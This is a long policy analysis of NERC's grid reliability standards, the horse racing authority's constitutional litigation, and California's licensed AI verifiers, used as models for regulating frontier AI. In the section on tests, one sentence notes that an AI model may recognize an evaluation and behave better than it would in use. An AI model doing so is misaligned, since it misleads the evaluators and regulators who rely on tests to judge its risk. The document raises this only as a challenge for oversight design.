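On August 14, 2003, a blackout that started in Ohio reached eight states and Canada. It caused between $4 billion and $10 billion in damage, according to NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the conclusions of the two governments' joint investigation.

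At 3:05 that afternoon, the Ohio grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then FirstEnergy, the utility that served the area around Cleveland and Akron, lost three major transmission lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its alarm system had also failed, so its operators did not understand what was happening. NERC's rules required them to return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line and to warn neighboring utilities of an emergency, but they did neither.

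NERC found seven violations of its standards, four by FirstEnergy and three involving the two organizations that coordinated the region's grid. NERC had no power to punish any of them. Its audits were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. In the notation used earlier, *S* was zero apart from any damage to a company's reputation.

Some of the worst failures involved no clear violation of a rule. Trees had caused the loss of all three lines, but NERC's standards did not define what a utility had to do about trees, or include detailed requirements for testing alarm systems. Other standards were ambiguous enough that FirstEnergy read them as permitting what it was doing. NERC and the industry had known that some standards were too vague but were slow to improve them. The Task Force blamed the companies at least as much as NERC, because the companies drafted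 and voted on the standards.

It concluded that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". The standards had to be clear as well as mandatory, because NERC's rules hardly mentioned trees, and a fine for breaking those rules would not have made FirstEnergy cut trees down.

### What Congress changed

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards binding. One section, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, let FERC certify a single reliability organization for the country. The organization had to be independent of the companies it regulated but give them fair representation in choosing its directors. FERC certified NERC in 2006 and approved the first mandatory standards the next year.

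The law binds all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid, whether or not they belong to NERC, so a company cannot escape its obligations by resigning. Under the law, electricity customers ultimately fund NERC through their bills. The law does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build new power plants or transmission lines.

### How a standard is made

A new standard begins as a formal request. If NERC's standards committee accepts it, a team of industry experts writes a draft and the industry votes. Votes are weighted by industry segment so that a segment with many members cannot outvote the others. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If it passes but some opponents submitted comments, the team answers them and holds a second ballot. A successful draft goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

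FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its view of how a standard affects competition. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter". Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC, by contrast, can change the rules of the bodies it supervises.

For several years a minority of the industry could block even a direct order from FERC. In 2007 FERC told NERC to strengthen a standard on equipment ratings by requiring owners to identify the component that limited how much power a line or generator could carry. For critical facilities, owners would also have to calculate how much more power the facility could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this would serve electricity traders rather than reliability. FERC rejected the objection,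 and nobody asked it to reconsider.

According to FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010), the draft won 70.01% of the vote in November 2008, enough to pass. But opponents had submitted comments, so NERC had to hold a second ballot. In December support fell to 57.37%, which ended the project under NERC's rules. NERC started again with a draft that left out the disputed requirement, and its board approved that version in May 2010.

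By then FERC had ordered NERC to change its voting rules. NERC and the trade associations protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to propose a solution to each problem, but could choose its own if it worked as well as FERC's. The dispute was part of a wider breakdown in relations. According to *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a law review article, FERC had found that NERC was ignoring some of its directives and acting on others too slowly.

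Section 321 of NERC's rules now lets the board go ahead with a standard that FERC ordered even if the industry has voted it down.

Thomas writes that FERC still cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately, but the statute is less clear-cut. It allows FERC to take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to make it obey an order. Even if FERC punished NERC for submitting a bad draft, it would still have to either accept the draft or leave companies without a new rule while NERC tried again.

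### Audits and fines

NERC leaves most inspections to regional bodies, which audit the main grid operators at least every three years. Companies also report many violations themselves. When a regional body or NERC decides on a penalty, it must give the company a chance to be heard and then file the case with FERC. The penalty can take effect 31 days after the filing. The company can ask FERC to review the penalty, but the request does not suspend it unless FERC says so. At FINRA, by contrast, Alpine Securities put off a penalty simply by appealing. FERC can also punish companies directly and can act when a violation is about to happen.

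The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. The largest settlement came in 2009, when Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, including $5 million to spend on its own system, over a blackout in Florida the year before. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. It withheld the company's name, but the press identified it as Duke Energy.

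Even the lower estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost is 160 times the largest settlement. But a modest fine may be enough to deter a traditional utility. It often gains little from a violation, because state regulators usually let it recover the cost of complying from its customers, while fines come out of profits. Companies that sell power in a competitive market can't count on recovering that cost, and neither can AI developers, so both have more to gain from violations.

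### Has the grid become more reliable?

The United States has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003. But in September 2011, the loss of a single line in Arizona led to a cascade that cut off about 2.7 million customers there, in Southern California and in Mexico. The binding standards had been in force for four years, and they required operators to be able to withstand the loss of a single line.

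The effect of compulsion on grid reliability is as hard to judge as INPO's effect on nuclear safety, because large blackouts were already rare before 2007 and no comparable companies were exempt. Utilities also bought better monitoring equipment after 2003 and would have trimmed more trees even without a law. NERC has tightened its standards as well as enforcing them, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of stricter standards.

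The case for compulsion is stronger on the narrower problems the Task Force identified. In 2003 a company that failed an audit could leave the problem unfixed, whereas now it risks a daily fine. Enforcement may have remained uneven after the law changed, though. The Task Force complained in 2004 that audits varied significantly from region to region, and in 2025 FERC was still asking NERC to report on whether the regional bodies were applying one of its standards consistently.

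### Fourteen years to a winter standard

In February 2011, a cold spell froze equipment at power plants in Texas and neighboring states, and grid operators had to cut power to millions of customers in rotation. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that plants prepare better for winter. NERC published voluntary guidance. FERC did not order a binding standard, although the 2005 law allowed it to.

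It happened again ten years later, in February 2021, and was much worse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, some for several days, and more than 200 people died. Many power plants froze, and others ran short of natural gas because wells and pipelines had also failed. Texas runs a largely separate grid and FERC does not regulate most of its electricity prices, but NERC's standards do apply there.

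The first binding winter rules took effect in April 2023 and required plant owners to have a cold-weather plan. They came from a project that NERC had started before the 2021 disaster. NERC drafted a stronger standard, EOP-012, in 2022, according to its *Project 2024-03 Revisions to EOP-012-2*. That standard was to require protection against freezing.

FERC approved the first version of the standard in February 2023 but told NERC to improve it within a year. FERC worried, for example, that the wording obscured which plants had to comply, because the standard covered plants required to run for "four hours or more" and contained several exemptions.

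More than 56% of the industry's weighted vote went against the revised draft on the first ballot, RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard* reports. In NERC's *Board Urges Action on Cold Weather Standard*, the board's chair, Ken DeFontes, said he was disappointed by the vote and cited an "overwhelming need" for strong protection. He also warned that NERC might miss FERC's deadline, according to Utility Dive.

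NERC met the deadline on the last day, February 16, 2024. In June, FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) again approved the standard and again called for changes. According to the American Public Power Association, FERC argued that the grid could not run reliably in such storms without enough working power plants. The second version took effect in October 2024.

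The third version did even worse with voters. According to NERC, it needed 67% to pass but won 44.54% on its second ballot, about two points more than on its first. In January 2025 the board used section 321 to take over. NERC staff and members of the drafting team prepared a new text, which NERC opened for 45 days of public comment. NERC filed the result with FERC on April 10, two weeks after FERC's deadline. FERC approved it on September 18, in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), and it took effect on October 1.

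The table divides up the time between FERC's first approval and its third.

| Period | What was happening | Months |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2023 to February 2024** | NERC revises the first version | 12 |
| **February to June 2024** | FERC reviews the second version | 4½ |
| **June 2024 to April 2025** | NERC revises the second version | 9½ |
| **April to September 2025** | FERC reviews the third version | 5 |

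NERC and its voters account for more than two-thirds of these 31 months. Plant owners had an obvious reason to vote no, because they would pay for the insulation and heaters while the public would bear most of the losses from a blackout. FERC's limited power also contributed to the delay. It could not edit the standard, so instead of replacing the wording it disliked in February 2023, it had to send NERC instructions and wait. It limited the effect of the delay by approving each version while ordering a better one, so plants had a standard in the meantime.

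The delay also held up a related standard on emergency operations. FERC approved that standard in February 2024 but put off deciding when companies would have to comply until it had seen the second version of EOP-012, according to NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting*.

Most of the delay came earlier, though. Nearly fifteen years passed between the 2011 cold spell and the third version of the standard, and FERC relied on voluntary guidance for the first ten. Section 321 existed for almost all of that period, but it helps only when FERC has ordered something. A supervisor's power to compel an industry does little good if the supervisor waits for a disaster before using it.

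Even a strict standard in 2012 would not have prevented everything that happened in 2021, because the statute covers the electric grid and NERC cannot require the owner of a gas well to protect it from freezing. An AI body might have a similar gap if it regulated developers but not the cloud companies that run their models.

### Tests that keep changing

Despite their delays, NERC's members agree on much of the physics involved. The basic rule of grid operation, known as N-1, is that the system must survive the loss of any single component. An engineer can list the components, simulate the loss of each and check whether voltages and power flows stay within known limits. The Task Force did this for FirstEnergy's grid months after the event. Everyone knew that pipes could freeze, so the disputes over EOP-012 were mostly about which plants had to comply and what they had to do.

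There is no equivalent list of the ways an AI model might cause harm. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in use. Deciding which developers to regulate is also difficult. Thomas would start with those whose models used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. He concedes that this threshold measures a model's scale rather than what it can do, and wants the supervisor to eventually replace it with a test of capability.

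An AI body that copied NERC's procedure would have trouble keeping such tests up to date. A two-thirds ballot gives companies time to catch technical mistakes, which on the grid can cause blackouts. But power plant equipment stays much the same for decades, while a developer can replace its leading model within months. FERC's *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025) notes that NERC must now report every two years on whether the winter standard is working. By the time an AI body filed its first report on that schedule, the models it had designed its tests for might already be out of use.

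## The horse racing authority and constitutional limits on private regulators

In 2020 Congress made a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the national regulator of thoroughbred racing, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modeled the law on the one that governs FINRA but did not give the FTC several of the powers that the SEC has over FINRA. Racing groups and several states sued, and federal appeals courts still disagree about whether these omissions make the law unconstitutional. A compulsory AI body would face similar lawsuits.

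### A private regulator for racing

Each state used to regulate its own racing. Support for national rules grew after a series of horse deaths at Santa Anita Park in California in 2019 and federal doping charges against prominent trainers in 2020. The authority began enforcing rules on racetrack safety in July 2022 and on doping and medication in May 2023, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute.

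The authority sends each proposed rule to the FTC, which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act and with existing rules. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's view.

The authority can also issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and suspensions, and sue. A private contractor, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, enforces the doping rules on its behalf. Someone who contests a doping charge goes to arbitration and can then appeal to an administrative law judge, the FTC and finally a federal court. The penalty normally applies in the meantime.

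In one case, investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. He had bought it long before the ban and forgotten it was there. The authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

Daily Racing Form reported in 2024 that tracks in Texas and Nebraska were avoiding the authority's jurisdiction by not sending their broadcasts to other states. For a track, *L* is therefore the money it would make from out-of-state betting. That amount is large for the Kentucky Derby, but some smaller tracks can apparently do without it.

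### Deaths on the track

The authority reported 0.90 racing deaths per 1,000 starts in 2024 at tracks under its rules, down from 1.23 in 2023. A start is one horse running in one race. Tracks outside its rules had a rate of 1.76 in 2024. With an illustrative 200,000 starts each year at the regulated tracks, racing deaths would have fallen from 246 to 180, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce.

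The authority's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The rate for all American thoroughbred racing had already fallen from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.25 in 2022, mostly before the authority had any rules in force. Tracks outside its jurisdiction are also a poor comparison, because they may have cheaper horses and fewer veterinarians. A better test would compare each track's rate before and after it came under the rules.

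The figures also leave out horses that die in training. If veterinarians now stop more unsound horses from racing, some of those horses may break down in morning workouts instead. Even so, the authority has published more useful evidence than INPO.

### How the courts divided

The private non-delegation doctrine goes back to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law under which private boards proposed coal prices to a federal commission. According to *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a law review commentary, the Court reasoned that the boards "functioned subordinately" to the commission, which had authority over them.

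In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the horse racing authority was not subordinate to the FTC, because the FTC could not reject the authority's rules merely for being bad policy. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" those rules, wording taken almost directly from the SEC's powers over FINRA. Every appeals court to consider the amendment has agreed that it solved the problem with rulemaking, but they have disagreed on whether it solved the problem with enforcement.

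| Date | Court | The authority's rulemaking | The authority's enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2022** | Fifth Circuit | Unconstitutional | Not decided |
| **March 2023** | Sixth Circuit | Constitutional, as amended | Constitutional |
| **July 2024** | Fifth Circuit | Constitutional, as amended | Unconstitutional |
| **September 2024** | Eighth Circuit | Constitutional, as amended | Constitutional |
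| **December 2025** | Sixth Circuit, again | Constitutional | Constitutional |
| **June 2026** | Fifth Circuit, again | Constitutional | Unconstitutional |

The Supreme Court decided a related case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, between the fourth and fifth rulings. Three days later, on June 30, 2025, it set aside the latest judgments of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits reached the same results as before. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again when FBT Gibbons wrote in July 2026.

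*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Telecom companies pay into it, and a private administrator projects how much money the fund will need. The Supreme Court found this arrangement constitutional because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept control. The FCC appointed the administrator's board, approved its budget, gave it instructions and could review its work afresh. The administrator made no policy, and its projections had no legal effect until the FCC accepted them.

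Under the doctrine that followed that case, a private body may advise and assist an agency if the agency has authority over it and keeps the power to decide. This rule is easy to apply to a body that only makes calculations, but it does not settle whether a private body may search someone's property or fine them if the agency reviews the case afterward.

### Control in theory and control in practice

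The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC's ability to take control is enough. The lawsuits attack the Act as a whole, so the challengers have to show that it would be invalid under all circumstances. But the FTC could, for example, adopt a rule requiring the authority to get permission before suing anyone. The FTC can also reconsider every penalty from scratch.

According to the Fifth Circuit, the statute itself must give the FTC control over the authority. Duncan (2026) argues in the court's latest opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, that Congress gave the authority the power to investigate and sue, and that the FTC cannot take that power back by writing a rule. Reviewing a penalty also comes too late, because by then the authority has searched the stable, charged the trainer and imposed the fine. Many people will settle before the FTC sees the case.

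The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest for lawsuits, because the Act lets the authority ask a court for an injunction without the FTC approving the decision beforehand or reviewing it afterward. The FTC does make the final decision on fines and suspensions, and the dispute there is over whether it steps in soon enough.

Duncan also lists powers that the SEC has over FINRA but the FTC lacks over the authority: the SEC can investigate brokers and enforce FINRA's rules itself, take enforcement away from FINRA, remove its directors for cause, and withdraw its recognition. The opinion expressly leaves open whether FINRA is constitutional even with these controls. It notes that the older decisions upholding FINRA dealt mainly with its rules, not with a challenge to its enforcement powers.

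The June 2026 ruling has changed little so far because the Fifth Circuit put it on hold. The Act remains in effect in most of the country, though FBT Gibbons reports that litigation has stopped its enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). In the latest known step, the federal government responded on August 28 with Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026). The justices are fairly likely to take up the issue because the appeals courts disagree.

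Meanwhile, individuals are bringing their own cases. In October 2026 a Florida trainer sued over doping penalties, arguing that a private regulator had overstepped its authority and that he should have had a jury (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*). Even if the Supreme Court upholds the Act as a whole, challenges like this one could limit how the authority uses its powers.

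### Alpine and penalties that cannot be undone

Alpine Securities, the Utah broker that FINRA tried to expel through its faster procedure, won a narrower ruling. The expulsion would have taken effect at once, so Alpine would probably have had to close before the SEC considered its appeal, and winning the appeal later would not have revived the firm.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. The court found that Alpine was likely to win its private non-delegation claim on this point, but let FINRA's hearing continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional.

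*Alpine* requires much less than the Fifth Circuit does. It concerns one penalty that would destroy a firm before any government official reviewed the merits, while the Fifth Circuit also objects to private searches and modest fines. A law creating an AI body would have to satisfy both courts, since a developer could sue in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

### A supervisor that answers to the president

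Courts have made government control of private regulators more important just as the president has gained more control over government agencies. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not stop the president from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had been the legal basis for independent agencies.

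Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". He named the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that can fine AI developers or stop them from releasing a model would probably not count as such an office.

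Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the private body, because the president can fire the head of any supervising agency. Thomas would therefore choose the agency for its expertise. The AI body's nonprofit board would protect it from politics. Its directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The agency could veto a new director but not appoint one.

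This would make it harder for a president to punish one developer or favor another by replacing a few officials. The board, its staff and its tests would stay the same when a new administration took office.

However, no elected official could dismiss a director who did the job badly. It would also be odd if Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, since the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but could protect directors whom neither had chosen. The SEC can remove FINRA's directors for cause, which is one of the controls that the Fifth Circuit found missing in horse racing. Thomas's design also omits this control, which makes the AI body more independent but easier to challenge in court. A sensible compromise would be to let the supervisor remove a director for proven misconduct, but not for a policy disagreement.

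The board's independence would be limited in any case, because the supervisor must be able to overrule it and the president can replace the supervisor. A hostile administration could therefore rewrite the body's rules without firing any board members. But it would have to do so openly, and Thomas would require it to give reasons and let a court review disputes. The board would therefore be better at slowing and exposing political interference than at preventing it.

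Horse racing offers an early example of a regulated company appealing to the government agency that oversees its private regulator. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC in September 2026 to review the authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. In April, after receiving a bill for about $2 million, the company had persuaded a federal district court that the authority's formula for charging fees was arbitrary. It may be right about the governance too, but it would also benefit from a weaker regulator. An AI developer with allies in the White House could similarly ask a federal agency to review its private regulator.

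### What a law for an AI body would need

The next table shows what would probably satisfy the strictest of these rulings. Courts have not approved each item separately, and some will be unnecessary if the Supreme Court agrees with the Sixth Circuit.

| What the AI body wants to do | What the government supervisor should do |
|---|---|
| **Adopt a rule** | Approve it before it takes effect, and have the power to rewrite it |
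| **Test a model or question staff** | Be able to direct or stop the examination |
| **Demand documents or search premises** | Give permission first |
| **Impose a fine or extra tests** | Confirm the penalty before it takes effect |
| **Stop a release in an emergency** | Sign the order itself, on the body's advice |
| **Expel a developer or revoke its permission to operate** | Review the whole case first |
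| **Sue a developer** | Bring the lawsuit itself, or be able to take it over and drop it |

The supervisor must be able to reject a rule because it is bad policy, not only because it conflicts with the statute. The power to rewrite rules also matters. FERC lacks that power, so an AI body modeled on NERC would face greater legal risk than one modeled on FINRA. Thomas wants to limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute. This limit seems compatible with the rulings, as long as the supervisor can still change any rule on those subjects.

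Tests need to change quickly, which is difficult if the supervisor must approve each change in advance. The supervisor could instead approve a general standard, such as a maximum level of help that a model may give someone trying to make a pathogen. The body could then replace individual test questions without prior approval, and the supervisor could reverse any change. A court might still object if the new questions in effect changed the standard.

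In an emergency, the body could act faster if it suspended a release on its own and the supervisor reviewed the suspension a few days later, but the Fifth Circuit rejected this sequence for much smaller penalties in horse racing. The legal problem largely disappears if the supervisor signs the suspension order. The supervisor would then need technical staff on call who could judge the body's evidence within hours, because merely forwarding the body's decisions would not be enough.

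The supervisor also needs its own investigators and enforcement powers to keep the industry body strict, even if the courts do not require them.

Conflicts of interest are a separate constitutional problem. The horsemen argued that the Act violated due process by letting people regulate their own competitors, as in the 1936 coal case. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, largely because no one with a financial interest in the horses covered by the Act may serve on the authority's board. Thomas's AI board would include people the developers elect. FINRA's board also includes people elected by the firms it regulates, so this does not necessarily make the AI board unconstitutional, but a director from one lab should not vote on a penalty against another.

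### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

Even a law that met all of these requirements would not satisfy Morgan (2026), who argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that there can be no FINRA for AI because "FINRA itself is unconstitutional". Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that had already made this argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

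Morgan's objection comes from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, not from private non-delegation. The president must nominate senior federal officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. FINRA's directors and examiners enforce federal law, but nobody appoints them in any of these ways. In his view, the SEC's power to overrule them does not solve the problem, because they should not be exercising federal power at all.

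A plaintiff made the same argument about the horse racing authority, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it in the same opinion that struck down the authority's enforcement powers. The court applied a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by a special law to pursue government aims and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horse racing authority was already a Delaware corporation when Congress passed the Act, and the government appoints none of its directors, so the court held that it is private and the clause does not apply.

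The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* replies that the test should be whether someone exercises significant federal power, not who created the corporation. Otherwise, Congress could avoid the clause by giving government power to private companies. The Fifth Circuit answers that the private non-delegation doctrine already prevents this.

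Under current law, Morgan's objection probably fails against a well-designed AI body. But the Fifth Circuit considered itself bound by the Amtrak case, and the Supreme Court could revise the test from that case. *Slaughter* suggests a majority of the justices take presidential control of executive power very seriously, so the objection is a real risk for any new statute.

Congress could deal with the objection by having the president or a department head appoint the directors. But the president could then probably fire them too, and the board would lose the independence that Thomas wants from it. Alternatively, the AI body could test models and recommend rules and penalties, while a government agency made every binding decision. That would closely resemble the arrangement in *Consumers' Research* and should survive a challenge even if Morgan is right about FINRA. Developers would still benefit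 from the body's expertise, but it could do nothing about a dangerous model if the agency ignored its advice.

Other countries might not face these problems. Britain's Parliament can give regulatory power to a private body by ordinary legislation, though human rights law still protects the people it regulates. Germany's constitutional court upheld compulsory membership in chambers of commerce in 2017. The European Union has its own limit, which dates from a 1958 judgment. In that case, its Court of Justice refused to let the executive give broad discretion to private bodies that managed a scrap metal scheme.

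## California's licensed verifiers and the case for competing bodies

Most of the industries examined so far have a single body in charge. The main alternative is for the state to license several private bodies to check AI developers and let each developer choose one. American bills call these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). California adopted a version of the idea on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. The law is much weaker than the proposals behind it, because developers don't have to hire an IVO and get little in return if they do.

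### Regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe the purest form of the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators work out the detailed rules and compete for clients. A regulator whose clients miss the government's target loses its license.

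Suppose the government decides that no released model may give an amateur significant help in making a pathogen. One private regulator might require developers to remove dangerous biology from the training data, while another might require them to monitor what users ask. If monitoring works as well at half the cost, developers will switch to the second regulator, and legislators won't have to guess which method is better. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that supporters of such schemes also make Thomas's points about the labs' superior knowledge and the slowness of legislation.

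The government must be able to tell whether the private regulators are achieving the result, though. That is easy with car accidents, which happen every day, but much harder with catastrophes. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those under a lax one have a 2% chance. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 95% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one. The government would probably see a clean record under both, so it would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping they would provide.

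### Ball's offer to developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. If certified, the developer would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation for harm) over what customers do with its models. For example, if someone used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victim could still sue the fraudster but not the developer.

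The commission would also audit the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that was lax. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, which might make the commission reluctant to revoke a license. If one body had certified four leading developers and had been careless with one of them, revoking its license would expose the other three to lawsuits too.

Ball thinks it is essential to have several bodies, because nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI and different bodies could try different approaches. He wants them to assess whole companies, including internal processes and models the public never sees, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

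The protection is worth no more to a developer than the damages and legal fees it would otherwise expect to pay. That amount is small if courts rarely hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes. Bankruptcy also limits what a developer could lose in lawsuits over an enormous catastrophe, so the protection may be least attractive for the most serious dangers.

### How California's bill shrank

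Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. The first version of the bill went further than his paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer could defeat almost any claim for injury or property damage by showing that a licensed body had certified the model. The defense also covered companies that used the model, and it excluded only intentional misconduct.

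The committee gave the example of a company that runs self-driving cars on certified software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to investigate, since knowing about a danger might make its conduct look intentional.

The committee also doubted that the state could keep the private bodies honest. California's attorney general would license them based on plans that they wrote and he could not modify. Each would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations qualified for the work.

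The state Chamber of Commerce and the trial lawyers who sue companies opposed the bill. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. By January 2026, the bill no longer included that presumption either, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A new state commission would now license the IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

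By July the plan was also for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for developers who wanted to show they went beyond what the law required. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI. Legislators then removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill.

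| Version | Who would license the private bodies | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Attorney general | Immunity from most injury and property claims |
| **Amendments agreed in April 2025** | Attorney general | A rebuttable presumption of due care |
| **January 2026** | New state commission | A certificate |
| **Amendments agreed in July 2026** | State agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit that a court may take into account |
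| **Law signed in September 2026** | State agency, using its own criteria | An audit that a court may take into account |

The Senate had passed the January version by 31 votes to 7. It approved the final one by 37 to 0.

### What the law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts California's Government Operations Agency in charge of licensing. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide what applicants must submit, which criteria an IVO must meet and how to suspend or remove one, but it has no deadline for licensing the first IVO.

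An IVO must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable ways to measure them. Applicants propose their own tests. The law does not specify an acceptable level of risk, and it no longer includes the power to certify a model or withdraw its certificate. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the two laws as setting the country's first standards for third-party audits, but SB 813 contains no technical standards. It requires the agency to consider existing ones and to hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

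The law explicitly does not require companies to get an IVO's approval to develop or release a model. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This benefit is small because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good industry practice, as the trial lawyers pointed out when they opposed the original immunity. CIO Dive notes that companies could already commission independent tests, too.

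The agency can remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity or failure to follow appropriate standards. Under the first version of the bill, the attorney general could also have revoked a license if a certified model caused significant harm. The bill no longer includes that ground, so it lacks the link between results and licenses that regulatory markets depend on.

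AB 1405 regulates the wider business of AI auditing. From January 1, 2029, anyone selling audits of whether a company's controls satisfy California's AI laws must first join a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

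Such audits could help enforce safety commitments. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and an auditor could check whether they do. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, and it requires the auditor to deliver the report only to the company that commissioned it. AB 1405 doesn't require that company to publish the report or send it to the state. An auditor's employees may report the auditor's misconduct to the authorities, but this doesn't give the public access to the auditor's findings about the developer.

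As of July 2026, California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, though several bills had included one. Business groups argued that AI auditing was too undeveloped, with few common standards and little accountability for auditors. California's new laws arrange for the state to license verifiers, but companies do not yet have to let them inspect anything. The laws might help to solve the problem that business groups described, and a later law could then require audits.

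### Compulsory verification in Washington

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. According to BillTrack50, it would require the largest developers to submit to continuing assessment by licensed IVOs, which would judge whether the developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for these developers at $5 billion in revenue. A new Commerce Department official would license the IVOs.

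According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, that official would write rules on conflicts of interest, sources of funding, what an assessment must include, and when an IVO loses its license. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying a suspension order could bring a fine of up to $10 million or a prison sentence, PolicyRisk says.

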